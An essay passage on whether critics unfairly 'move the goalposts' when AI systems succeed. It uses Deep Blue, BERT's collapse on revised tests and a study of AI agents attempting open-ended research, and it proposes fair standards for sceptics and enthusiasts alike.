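Nguyen observes that people changed what they counted as intelligence as AI systems succeeded at tasks that had once been difficult. Many people thought only an intelligent being could play chess very well. After IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, many said it had merely searched through enormous numbers of moves. Defenders of AI complain that critics respond this way to every success, so that no success can ever count.

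Sometimes the critics are right to change the test. Deep Blue could not do anything else that people expect of a clever chess player, such as learn another game from a short explanation. Its victory showed that good chess was weaker evidence of general intelligence than people had thought. Similarly, BERT's score collapsed when researchers altered its test so that words such as "not" no longer helped to predict the answer. This gave them a good reason to stop trusting the original score.

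In both cases, the critics could name something the old test had missed and point to a system that passed without having it. A critic who says only that the system "still doesn't really understand" has done neither. A critic's objection is also stronger if she would have applied the new test before the system succeeded, or if she says now what result would satisfy her. Otherwise she can keep adding requirements indefinitely.

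A sceptic who proposes a new standard for understanding should be willing to apply it to people as well. If she denies that a model understands contract law because it misses one unusual clause in 200, she should check how many solicitors would have found it. A machine may need extra tests because it fails in ways that people don't, but then she should be able to describe the failure she is looking for. The same rules apply to enthusiasts, who can evade an unwelcome result by dropping a test after their favourite model fails it, or by blaming the software around the model without testing that explanation.

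Kirgis and colleagues do fairly well by these rules. They explain why they asked for open-ended research after other agents had beaten human experts at narrower research tasks, which could otherwise look like moving the bar. The narrower tasks, they say, leave out skills such as deciding what evidence would answer a question and recognising when to start again. They used the standard that human authors have to meet, and they got similar results when they repeated one experiment with a different model and different software. They also admit that progress in AI may not depend on open-ended research, so an agent could fail their test and still speed up the field. They plan to try stronger models. If one of those writes a paper that the original authors would accept, anyone who still denies that it can do such research will have to say what the authors overlooked.

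Suppose someone thinks that understanding requires experience and said from the beginning that no performance would be enough. She has not changed her standard if she remains unconvinced when a model passes another exam. She may be wrong about what understanding is, but she is evading the result only if she once agreed that passing the exam would change her mind.
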